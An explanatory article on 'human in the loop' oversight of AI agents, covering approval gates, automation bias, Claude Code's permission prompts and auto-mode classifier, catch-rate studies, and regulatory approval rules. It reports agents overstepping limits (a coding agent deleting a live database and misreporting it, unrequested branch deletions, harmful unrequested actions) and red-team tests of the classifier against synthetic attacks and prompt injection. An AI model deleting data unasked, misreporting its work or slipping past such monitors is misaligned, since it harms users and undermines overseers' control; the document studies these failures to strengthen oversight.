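# "Human in the loop" in AI security design, board reporting and law

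## What the phrase means and what it assumes

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve or decide on an automated system's action before it takes effect. Security architects, executives and lawmakers use the phrase to say that someone checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. It is one form of human oversight, the legal term for any arrangement by which people monitor, override or stop a system.

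Suppose a software engineer asks an AI system to free up space on her company's servers. The system lists the databases, finds one that no program has read for months, and writes a command to delete it permanently. Before the command runs, a box appears on her screen with buttons to allow or refuse the deletion.

The system in this scene is an agent, which is an AI system that carries out several steps by itself, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. The box is an approval gate, a point where software pauses an agent's action until a person or another program allows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silent deletion among the harms that agents can do, and cites a 2025 news report about a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a live database and then misreported what it had done.

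A person is in the loop when the system can't act until she approves. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reserves this position for slow, separate decisions, such as planning a flight path, where the person has time to evaluate each recommendation. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in, like the supervisor of a fleet of driverless vehicles with a stop button at hand. If she does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas in the loop it would be blocked. A person is out of the loop when the system acts without approval or supervision, as a probe beyond regular radio contact has to.

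### One phrase, several jobs

Mitchell and colleagues trace the current usage to three origins: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In the aviation tradition, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. This tradition covers plant control rooms as well as cockpits, since one of the works they cite for it, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), deals mainly with process industries and takes only some examples from the flight deck. The loop in this tradition was an actual circuit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes back to an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-workers, in which sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors that move the machine. Sheridan's group extended that circuit to a person who could monitor, operate or reprogram the controller.

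In the weapons tradition, the phrase concerns permission to use force. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which includes a case study of American rules on autonomous weapons, distinguishes three cases. A human is in the loop if the machine selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, on the loop if a human can override the machine's action, and out of the loop if the machine needs no human input.

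In machine learning, the loop is a training cycle in which people label data or correct a model's answers, and developers use this input to improve the model. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the example of anyone who marks an email as spam, who is one of many humans in the filter's loop. Marking the email doesn't block it, because it has already arrived. Wilson and colleagues point out that learning loops were not designed to provide oversight.

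The engineer at the approval gate can have all three jobs. She prevents accidents and authorises consequential acts, and the agent's developer may also use her decisions as training data. Mitchell and colleagues see a danger in combining these jobs. If the developer treats approvals as evidence of success, training rewards whatever led a tired reviewer to approve a plan quickly, and later versions of the agent may produce smoother summaries that invite less scrutiny. They base their argument for this feedback loop on related findings and have not measured it in a deployed system.

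Ordinary speech adds a fourth meaning. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants information and normally won't act on it. Wilson and colleagues think this sense has merged with the engineers' sense, so that listeners take the phrase to mean control when the speaker has only arranged for someone to receive reports. *Society-in-the-Loop* also applies the term to programmers working during the multi-year development of a self-driving car. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition, "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They name the promotional use of the phrase "humanwashing", after "greenwashing".

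*Humanwashing* argues for dropping the loop metaphor altogether for deployed decision systems because they have no return path. A credit score, for example, goes to a bank and does not flow back to the sources of the data. That objection is weaker for agents, because an agent that proposes a command, waits for an answer and then continues does have a path to a person and back. The paper's questions for anyone who meets the phrase are more useful: whether the human is there during training or during decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

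In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which distinguish three approaches to human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the Guidelines describe as neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, if at all. The Guidelines' definition of "on the loop" is looser than the engineers' version, because monitoring need not include a way to stop the system.

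The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made clear that the Guidelines were not binding. Article 14 of the EU AI Act later made human oversight a legal duty. In discussing the three approaches, the Commission added that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. A company that cannot have a person review every action beforehand should therefore test the system more and govern it more strictly.

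### Five conditions for a working safeguard

A person who reviews an AI system's requests is a safeguard only if five conditions hold. She must be able to act before the harm occurs (timing) and to review all the requests she receives (capacity). She needs evidence that does not come only from the system under review (information), and she must weigh that evidence well (judgement). She must also be free to refuse, and her refusal must take effect (authority).

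Each condition can fail separately. Three of the following cases come from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

- Timing: some faults in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds, so that, as Bainbridge wrote, only an automatic response can deal with them.
- Capacity: an agent can generate plans, tool calls and text faster than its user can meaningfully read them.
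- Information: pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had too little insight into the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and they hesitated or struggled to override it before two fatal crashes.
- Judgement: when 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, their accuracy fell significantly wherever the suggestion was wrong.
- Authority: when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

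Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. The engineer may have all afternoon and full authority to refuse, and still approve the wrong deletion if the box shows only the agent's own description of the database. The overall measure of her work is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops. An organisation can estimate it by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer finds. Airport security already tests baggage screeners with artificial threats in X-ray images, and Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who oversee agents. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

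A different list comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and hold that a person is effective if and only if she has four things:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
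- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and an action that would avert it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, which for an overseer means that she wants to reduce the risk.

Causal power closely matches authority. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Epistemic access covers information and much of judgement. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, so it overlaps with capacity and judgement.

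Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as an inhibitor rather than as a fifth condition. A person given a few seconds' warning may not have the knowledge she needs, and a person whose button works only for a split second lacks the power to act. They also deliberately omit competence, because they define a competent person as one who knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. This keeps the definition economical, but separate conditions for timing and capacity are more useful to someone building an approval gate, who can count the seconds available and the requests per hour before a reviewer is hired.

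The five conditions do not include motive. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness in a hiring tool while also inviting only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting applicants who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. A reviewer in that position may have time, evidence, skill and authority and still let unfair rankings stand, a failure that the five conditions cover only indirectly, as poor judgement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that an interface designer cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating.

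Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. A reviewer who lacks any one of them is therefore not morally responsible for the mistakes she misses, though they caution against reading their account as a legal test. *Society-in-the-Loop* records one common reason for having a human in the loop, the assurance that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake. Sterz and colleagues' account weakens that reason, because an organisation can name such a person without giving her any means to prevent mistakes.

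### Attention, habit and lost practice

Judgement is the condition that outsiders find hardest to inspect. One well-known effect that weakens it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias grows with the machine's reliability. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for people to spend their time on other work, and they grow careless after months without a bad outcome. The bias can reduce a human decision to a formality. The EDPS describes a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers kept the final say over what happened to a suspect but frequently followed the score. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were automatic where people rely on it this heavily.

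Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows from many repeated approval requests. It differs from automation bias in that the reviewer has stopped reading the requests, rather than trusting the machine's answers. Sterz and colleagues suggest countering automation bias by having a person form her own view of a case before she sees the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reducing fatigue through fewer, larger decisions, with the agent finishing a logical unit of work before presenting all of it for review. Adding approval gates can therefore lower the share of problems that reviewers catch, even as it brings a system closer to the textbook meaning of "in the loop".

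Bainbridge's argument applies even to an operator who is alert and sceptical. Designers automate a process because they regard the human as unreliable, then leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate, above all handling emergencies. Taking over demands more skill than usual, but manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have only a beginner's skill when she takes over. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but an emergency allows no such preparation.

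Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it follows its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

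Some of this applies to AI agents better than the rest. The half-hour limit concerns people watching quiet screens, so it fits a person on the loop. The engineer at an approval gate has the opposite problem, a stream of requests, though her agent waits for her. Both risk losing skill through lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a study by Budzyń and co-authors that linked exposure to AI with a decline in endoscopists' skill, though the study was observational and so cannot rule out other causes. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a multi-step plan is still running.

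The phrase also assumes that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and co-authors, who found that combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations showed losses on decision-making tasks and gains on creative ones. They also showed losses where the AI alone outperformed the human, and gains where it did not. These results measure overall performance, but an approval gate has a narrower purpose. A reviewer who adds delay and a few needless refusals may still be worth having if she stops one irreversible deletion. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence on oversight mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and a method that sends a case to a person only when the system cannot narrow its answer to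 a single option. On certain tasks, having people choose from the machine's shortlist made the combined decisions more accurate.

Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to practise controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or to train on a simulator if that was impossible. She expected the most reliable systems to need the largest training budgets, because their operators would otherwise get the least experience. Mitchell and colleagues similarly ask companies that use agents to have the people who approve an agent's work also do that work regularly without it.

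## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in plain language, and the agent reads her files, edits code and runs commands on her computer to complete it. Before August 2026, it asked by default for her permission to take most actions that could change something. New sessions now usually start with a second AI model deciding instead of her. Anthropic has published figures on both arrangements, so readers can compare how many dangerous commands people and the model stop at the same approval step.

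### One command in two modes

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies can exist both on a developer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them.

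In Manual mode, the agent may list the branches without asking, because reading changes nothing, but the deletion command opens a permission prompt. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask about such commands again. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the prompt can also offer to approve the command and switch the rest of the session to auto mode. She is in the loop in the strict sense, because the command can't run until she answers and she can stop it by refusing. The software therefore meets the conditions of timing and authority. Whether the other three conditions are met depends on how many prompts she has already answered that day, whether she knows that a colleague still needs one of the branches, and whether she notices that the command affects the shared server.

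In auto mode the same command passes through up to three steps, and the first one that applies decides.

1. Claude Code compares the action with rules that the developer or her company has written. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule sends it to the developer, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost any code, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the later check.
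2. If no rule matches, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project folder, apart from some protected ones. Developers can inspect and reverse such edits afterwards through version control, the system that records each change to the code.
3. Everything else, including the deletion of the branches, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the action before it runs.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage looks at the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

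Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the contents of files and web pages from the classifier's input, leaving mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands. If the agent claims that the user implicitly approved a deletion, the classifier never receives that claim. A developer responding to a permission prompt has usually just read the agent's account of its own work, so the classifier's information is more independent on this point.

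In the branch example, Anthropic expects the classifier to block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on her own machine. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the developer decides whether to allow the action. If she approves it, auto mode resumes.

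This escalation works only if somebody is there to answer. In the first version, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and the agent continues.

Auto mode moves the developer from in the loop to on the loop, and sometimes out of it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three finished sets of code changes. Nobody watched it run, so his oversight consisted of reading the results in the morning. The classifier helps protect this later check by blocking the agent, by default, from merging changes that no person has approved.

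### Who still gets the prompts

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode as a research preview. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as their starting mode.

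Enterprise customers now get auto mode by default as well. Anthropic (2026) stated in its 28 September release notes that interactive sessions start in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless someone has configured another mode. The change covers the terminal and the code editor VS Code. The third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), rechecked against the software on 12 November, gives the same default.

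Claude Code still starts in Manual mode in two cases: for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and in scripted runs with no mode set. In those scripted runs, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged approval in advance.

A company whose security policy promises that developers approve an agent's commands can therefore lose that control through a software update. Setting Manual as the starting mode only partly restores it, because a developer can still switch to auto mode with a key press. To make the prompts compulsory, administrators also have to disable auto mode. Alternatively, they can leave auto mode on and write ask rules for a short list of commands, which then go to a person even when the classifier would have allowed them.

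### What people approve

Anthropic's users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when the company introduced auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. The two numbers don't establish a trend, because some users had moved to auto mode in the meantime and no longer answered most prompts.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users approve commands without reading them. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but infers from how high the rate is that many users click through by reflex. Only the catch rate, the share of harmful commands that users reject, could show whether they are reviewing effectively.

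The settings that users choose are stronger evidence, because they show people removing the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command. Another 43% have rules that allow a general-purpose programming language to run, which Anthropic regards as equivalent in practice. 62% of users had at some time used a mode that skips the prompts or had told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips them. A security team would be wrong to count those sessions as having a human in the loop, because the user has switched the prompts off.

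Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how people use its agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. User interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns over the same range. The newsletter interprets this as a deliberate move from checking each action to monitoring the whole, and concludes that approving each action is not a reliable main safeguard at scale. The rise in interruptions is consistent with that interpretation, but it could also occur simply because developers who no longer refuse actions beforehand have more mistakes left to interrupt. The figures also don't show how many interruptions came in time.

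### Why plans get a closer reading

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Claude writes these plans in a separate mode, where it explores the code and proposes changes without editing anything. Users can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell Claude what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

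That choice of answers explains part of the gap. People routinely ask for changes to a plan when designing software. If Anthropic counts such a request as a rejection, many of the 39% are requests for revisions rather than refusals of something dangerous, and the figure overstates how much more vigilant people are.

Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. A developer can compare a plan with what she wants from the finished program, but to judge a deletion command she must work out which machines it affects and who depends on them. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) relied on the plan even when they reviewed finished work. They treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of doing the harder work of reading the code. Many had put considerable effort into drafting the plan with the agent, so they knew it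 well.

The shortcut is sound only if the agent follows the plan. A developer who approves a plan and then chooses auto mode has reviewed what the agent intends to do but relies on the classifier to check what it does. Even if the user in the branch incident had approved a plan with the line "remove old branches", she might not have learned that the agent meant the shared ones.

General carelessness does not explain the difference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This may be partly because a prompt holds up the work until the developer answers, while code stays on the screen for as long as she needs to read it.

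Respondents who knew about the dangers did not report more careful approval either. After adjustment for agent use and recruitment method, those who had heard of incidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions without close review. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than the others for six of seven types of action. These self-reported correlations don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they are evidence against the idea that a warning or a training slide about past accidents is enough to make approval careful.

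### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

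The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

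There were 137 commands that both the person and the classifier stopped, and 110 that both missed. If either could block a command, they would have stopped 943 together. Adding the person to the classifier thus raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is six more commands stopped, and it required the testers to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse these as any other command, which suggests that the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise. A company that adds a person behind a classifier therefore can't calculate their combined catch rate as if their mistakes were unrelated.

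Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Testers who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so they may make up more of the later group. The low starting rate is more troubling than the decline, because even testers who had answered few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands. On these numbers, an employer that eliminated fatigue within sessions would raise the catch rate only to about 17%.

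The study is limited evidence about developers at work. Anthropic sells Claude Code and advertises that auto mode lets the agent work longer and helps teams ship more changes, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. A developer who recognises the name of her own company's database may react differently. The catch rate also does not measure needless refusals, since a reviewer who blocked everything would score 100%. The figure of 0.4% for harmless actions blocked comes from a different test, on work by Anthropic's own staff.

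These limits cast more doubt on the 13.6% figure than on the finding that the classifier had a higher catch rate than people. To match the classifier on real projects, people would need a catch rate more than six times as high as theirs in the study.

### Evidence from real sessions and from attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

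This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have offered more opportunities to damage something important. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the monitoring flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the 2.4% shrinks without any reduction in harm. The figures do establish that serious unrequested damage occurred in sessions where a person was approving the actions.

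Anthropic contracted outside firms to test auto mode against deliberate attacks, and published the results. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

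A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models rather than the classifier, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with the permission checks switched off.

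The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and thinks auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, which worries him more than accidents do. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that safety doesn't depend on a person or classifier recognising a bad command. Resilient Cyber similarly recommends fixed technical limits alongside AI-based checks, but regards an imperfect classifier as a clear improvement for the many users who would otherwise have no checks.

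The developers' survey independently supports the finding that people approve commands without close review, but its data are self-reported and cannot confirm the 13.6% figure.

### Where Anthropic still wants a person

The earlier test that accompanied auto mode's release gave a worse result. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so it is skewed towards overstepping that people notice.

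In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic's engineering post presents auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, as a substantial improvement for someone who had been skipping every check, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully. The classifier has to infer what a developer meant by her request, which she already knows when she reviews the commands herself.

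In August, after the tester study, Anthropic repeated its advice that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The study gives reason to doubt this advice, because people in it caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice may still be sound if people catch more when they review a single change to a live system and expect it to be risky than when they answer their fortieth prompt of an afternoon. That is plausible, but the study measured only the second situation.

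In the accounts that Vorwerck collected, some of Anthropic's customers divide the work in the same way, reserving human review for a small set of actions that affect other people or live systems. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. The Nuro engineer reviews each message himself when the agent comments on a colleague's code. At Garner Health, a platform manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their accounts show how satisfied users arrange their checks, not how often the checks succeed.

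When repeated blocks automatically return control to the developer, she sees an action that has already been stopped, so she can't catch anything the classifier missed. She can only confirm the block or undo it. In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. A prompt that follows several blocks is rarer and should make her more careful, but if she approves the action out of habit, the escalation lowers the catch rate.

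### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The decline within a session is a short-term example of Mitchell and colleagues' broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the longer people supervise agents, the worse they become at it, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost skill through lack of practice. A developer who hands over the work has fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives, so she is less equipped to judge whether to approve a prompt.

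Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests, and describe themselves as distant from the code they must review. As evidence of lasting loss of ability, Mitchell and colleagues cite the study of endoscopists and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They add that users tend to prefer AI systems that agree with them, so a reviewer's satisfaction doesn't show that her review is working.

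The evidence on attention is more relevant to permission prompts than the evidence on ability, which includes brain connectivity measured during essay writing rather than how many bad commands a reviewer catches. The tester study supports the claim about attention, with the reservations already given, but it cannot show a loss of skill. Lost skill would be the more lasting problem, because a tired reviewer may recover overnight but one who no longer understands the system will not. Separating the two effects would require testing the same developers over months of working with agents. Until then, the claim that reviewers lose skill is a reasonable inference from other occupations.

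Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups:

- Friction at chosen moments, such as a question before a consequential approval about which assumption it rests on.
- Better-designed decisions, with fixed limits on what the agent may do alone and automated checks for anything that needs no judgement.
- Monitoring of the reviewer, for example whether she spends less time on each request while her approval rate stays the same.
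- Training, both in the underlying work and in noticing when her own attention is failing.
- Scheduling, with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long or high-stakes runs.
- Roles that separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval, and that remove output targets which punish careful reading.

They expect no single measure to be enough, and some of the measures are new proposals. Breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and later audits have an advantage over the others because they don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the moment of approval, so they still work when that judgement declines. But early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, which gives a company selling an agent a reason to leave such measures out.

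Breaks and rotation address the fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5%, but not the low starting point. Raising that requires changing what the reviewer sees and how often the software asks her, which is the purpose of the first two groups of remedies. Anthropic tested the existing prompt against a classifier and did not test an improved prompt. The 13.6% human catch rate therefore does not refute Mitchell and colleagues, whose argument implies that a prompt like the existing one would perform poorly. However, a redesigned prompt would have to raise the human catch rate several times over to compete with the classifier's 89%.

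Auto mode resembles the automated check, one of the proposals by Mitchell and colleagues, but goes further. They would use machines to verify properties that need no judgement and save the person's attention for the rest. Anthropic's classifier also judges whether the user consented, and most of its mistakes in the 52 cases Anthropic examined were about consent. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules still require oversight. The classifier's 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands is consistent with that answer.

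One of the six groups is hard to apply to a permission prompt because the developer who answers the prompt also asked for the work, so each refusal delays her own task. To separate those roles, a company has to send the permission request to someone else.

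## Approval steps across a company's agents

A company can send an agent's approval request to someone who did not ask for the work. That reviewer has less to gain from a quick approval than a developer approving steps in her own task. But the reviewer also knows less about the task's purpose and may receive requests from dozens of agents instead of one. The number of requests is the harder problem, because a company can quickly add more agents than a reviewer has time to check.

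### The path of one payment

Suppose an agent in a manufacturer's accounts department reads invoices and pays suppliers. An invoice for $48,000 arrives with bank details that differ from those on file, and the agent prepares a transfer to the new account. In a common enterprise design, the transfer then goes through six steps.

1. Identity: the agent signs in as itself, without borrowing an employee's password, so the company can tell which agent acted and on whose behalf.
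2. Permissions: the payment system checks whether this agent may make such a transfer at all. An agent with a limit of $40,000 would get no further, and nobody would receive a request.
3. Policy: software sorts the transfer by its possible damage and by how easily someone could undo it. A $200 payment to a known supplier goes through, while a large one to an unfamiliar account needs a person's approval.
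4. Pause: the software holds the transfer and saves the agent's progress, so that the agent can continue hours later.
5. Request: a named approver in the finance team receives the amount, the old and new bank details, and the reason for the escalation.
6. Log: the system records what the agent proposed, what the approver saw, what she decided and when.

Programmers can add an approval pause with little effort. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) points out that toolkits for building agents, such as LangGraph, include one but leave each company to decide which actions need approval.

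Whether the approver can judge the transfer depends on what the request contains. If she sees only the agent's summary, which says that the supplier has changed banks, she has the same information that may have misled the agent. The company can also show her the old bank details and a telephone number for the supplier, both taken directly from its supplier records, so that she can call to check. A colleague who had ordered the goods might have known at once whether the change was genuine, but an approver in another department needs this extra evidence.

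The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design of this kind on 3 July 2026 in a white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It developed the paper with eight financial and payments companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, SAFR has four components: an identity layer, a repository of the rules for each agent, an engine that checks every proposed action against those rules, and an audit log. Fintech News Singapore lists initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications among the actions SAFR covers.

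Every action under SAFR has one of four outcomes, including running automatically, running with a flag for later review, and pausing. Only a pause that lasts until a person decides puts that person in the loop. Someone who reads a flag on Monday about a payment that left on Friday can at best try to recover the money. The design relies mainly on automatic checks because, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains, agents increasingly act "at a speed beyond practical human intervention".

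### How standards and regulators word the human's role

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. According to its November 2025 edition, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the ability to deny the use of a tool. In technical standards, a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason, whereas MUST marks a requirement. A product with no approval step can therefore still conform. The ability to deny is also weaker than a duty to approve. A stop button beside a running agent arguably provides that ability, even though the person with the button is on the loop rather than in it.

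OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security checklists, recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before an application built on a language model takes them. This advice is in its 2025 list of risks for such applications, under the heading of excessive agency. OWASP also recommends measures there that need no reviewer, such as removing functions and permissions that the application does not need.

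In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. The paper is a request for comments and sets no standard. One problem it raises is how to link an agent's identity to a person's to support human-in-the-loop authorisation. Without that link, the manufacturer's log might show which agent sent the $48,000 but not which employee had the authority to allow it.

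Singapore has a general framework for agents as well as its financial one. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to make sure the people giving approval remain effective.

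SAFR does not bind banks either. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations. The separate Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026, do set out supervisory expectations and come closest to a binding rule. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) lists human oversight among the controls that MAS expects, alongside testing, monitoring and cybersecurity. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a financial institution has followed them when it assesses the institution's risk.

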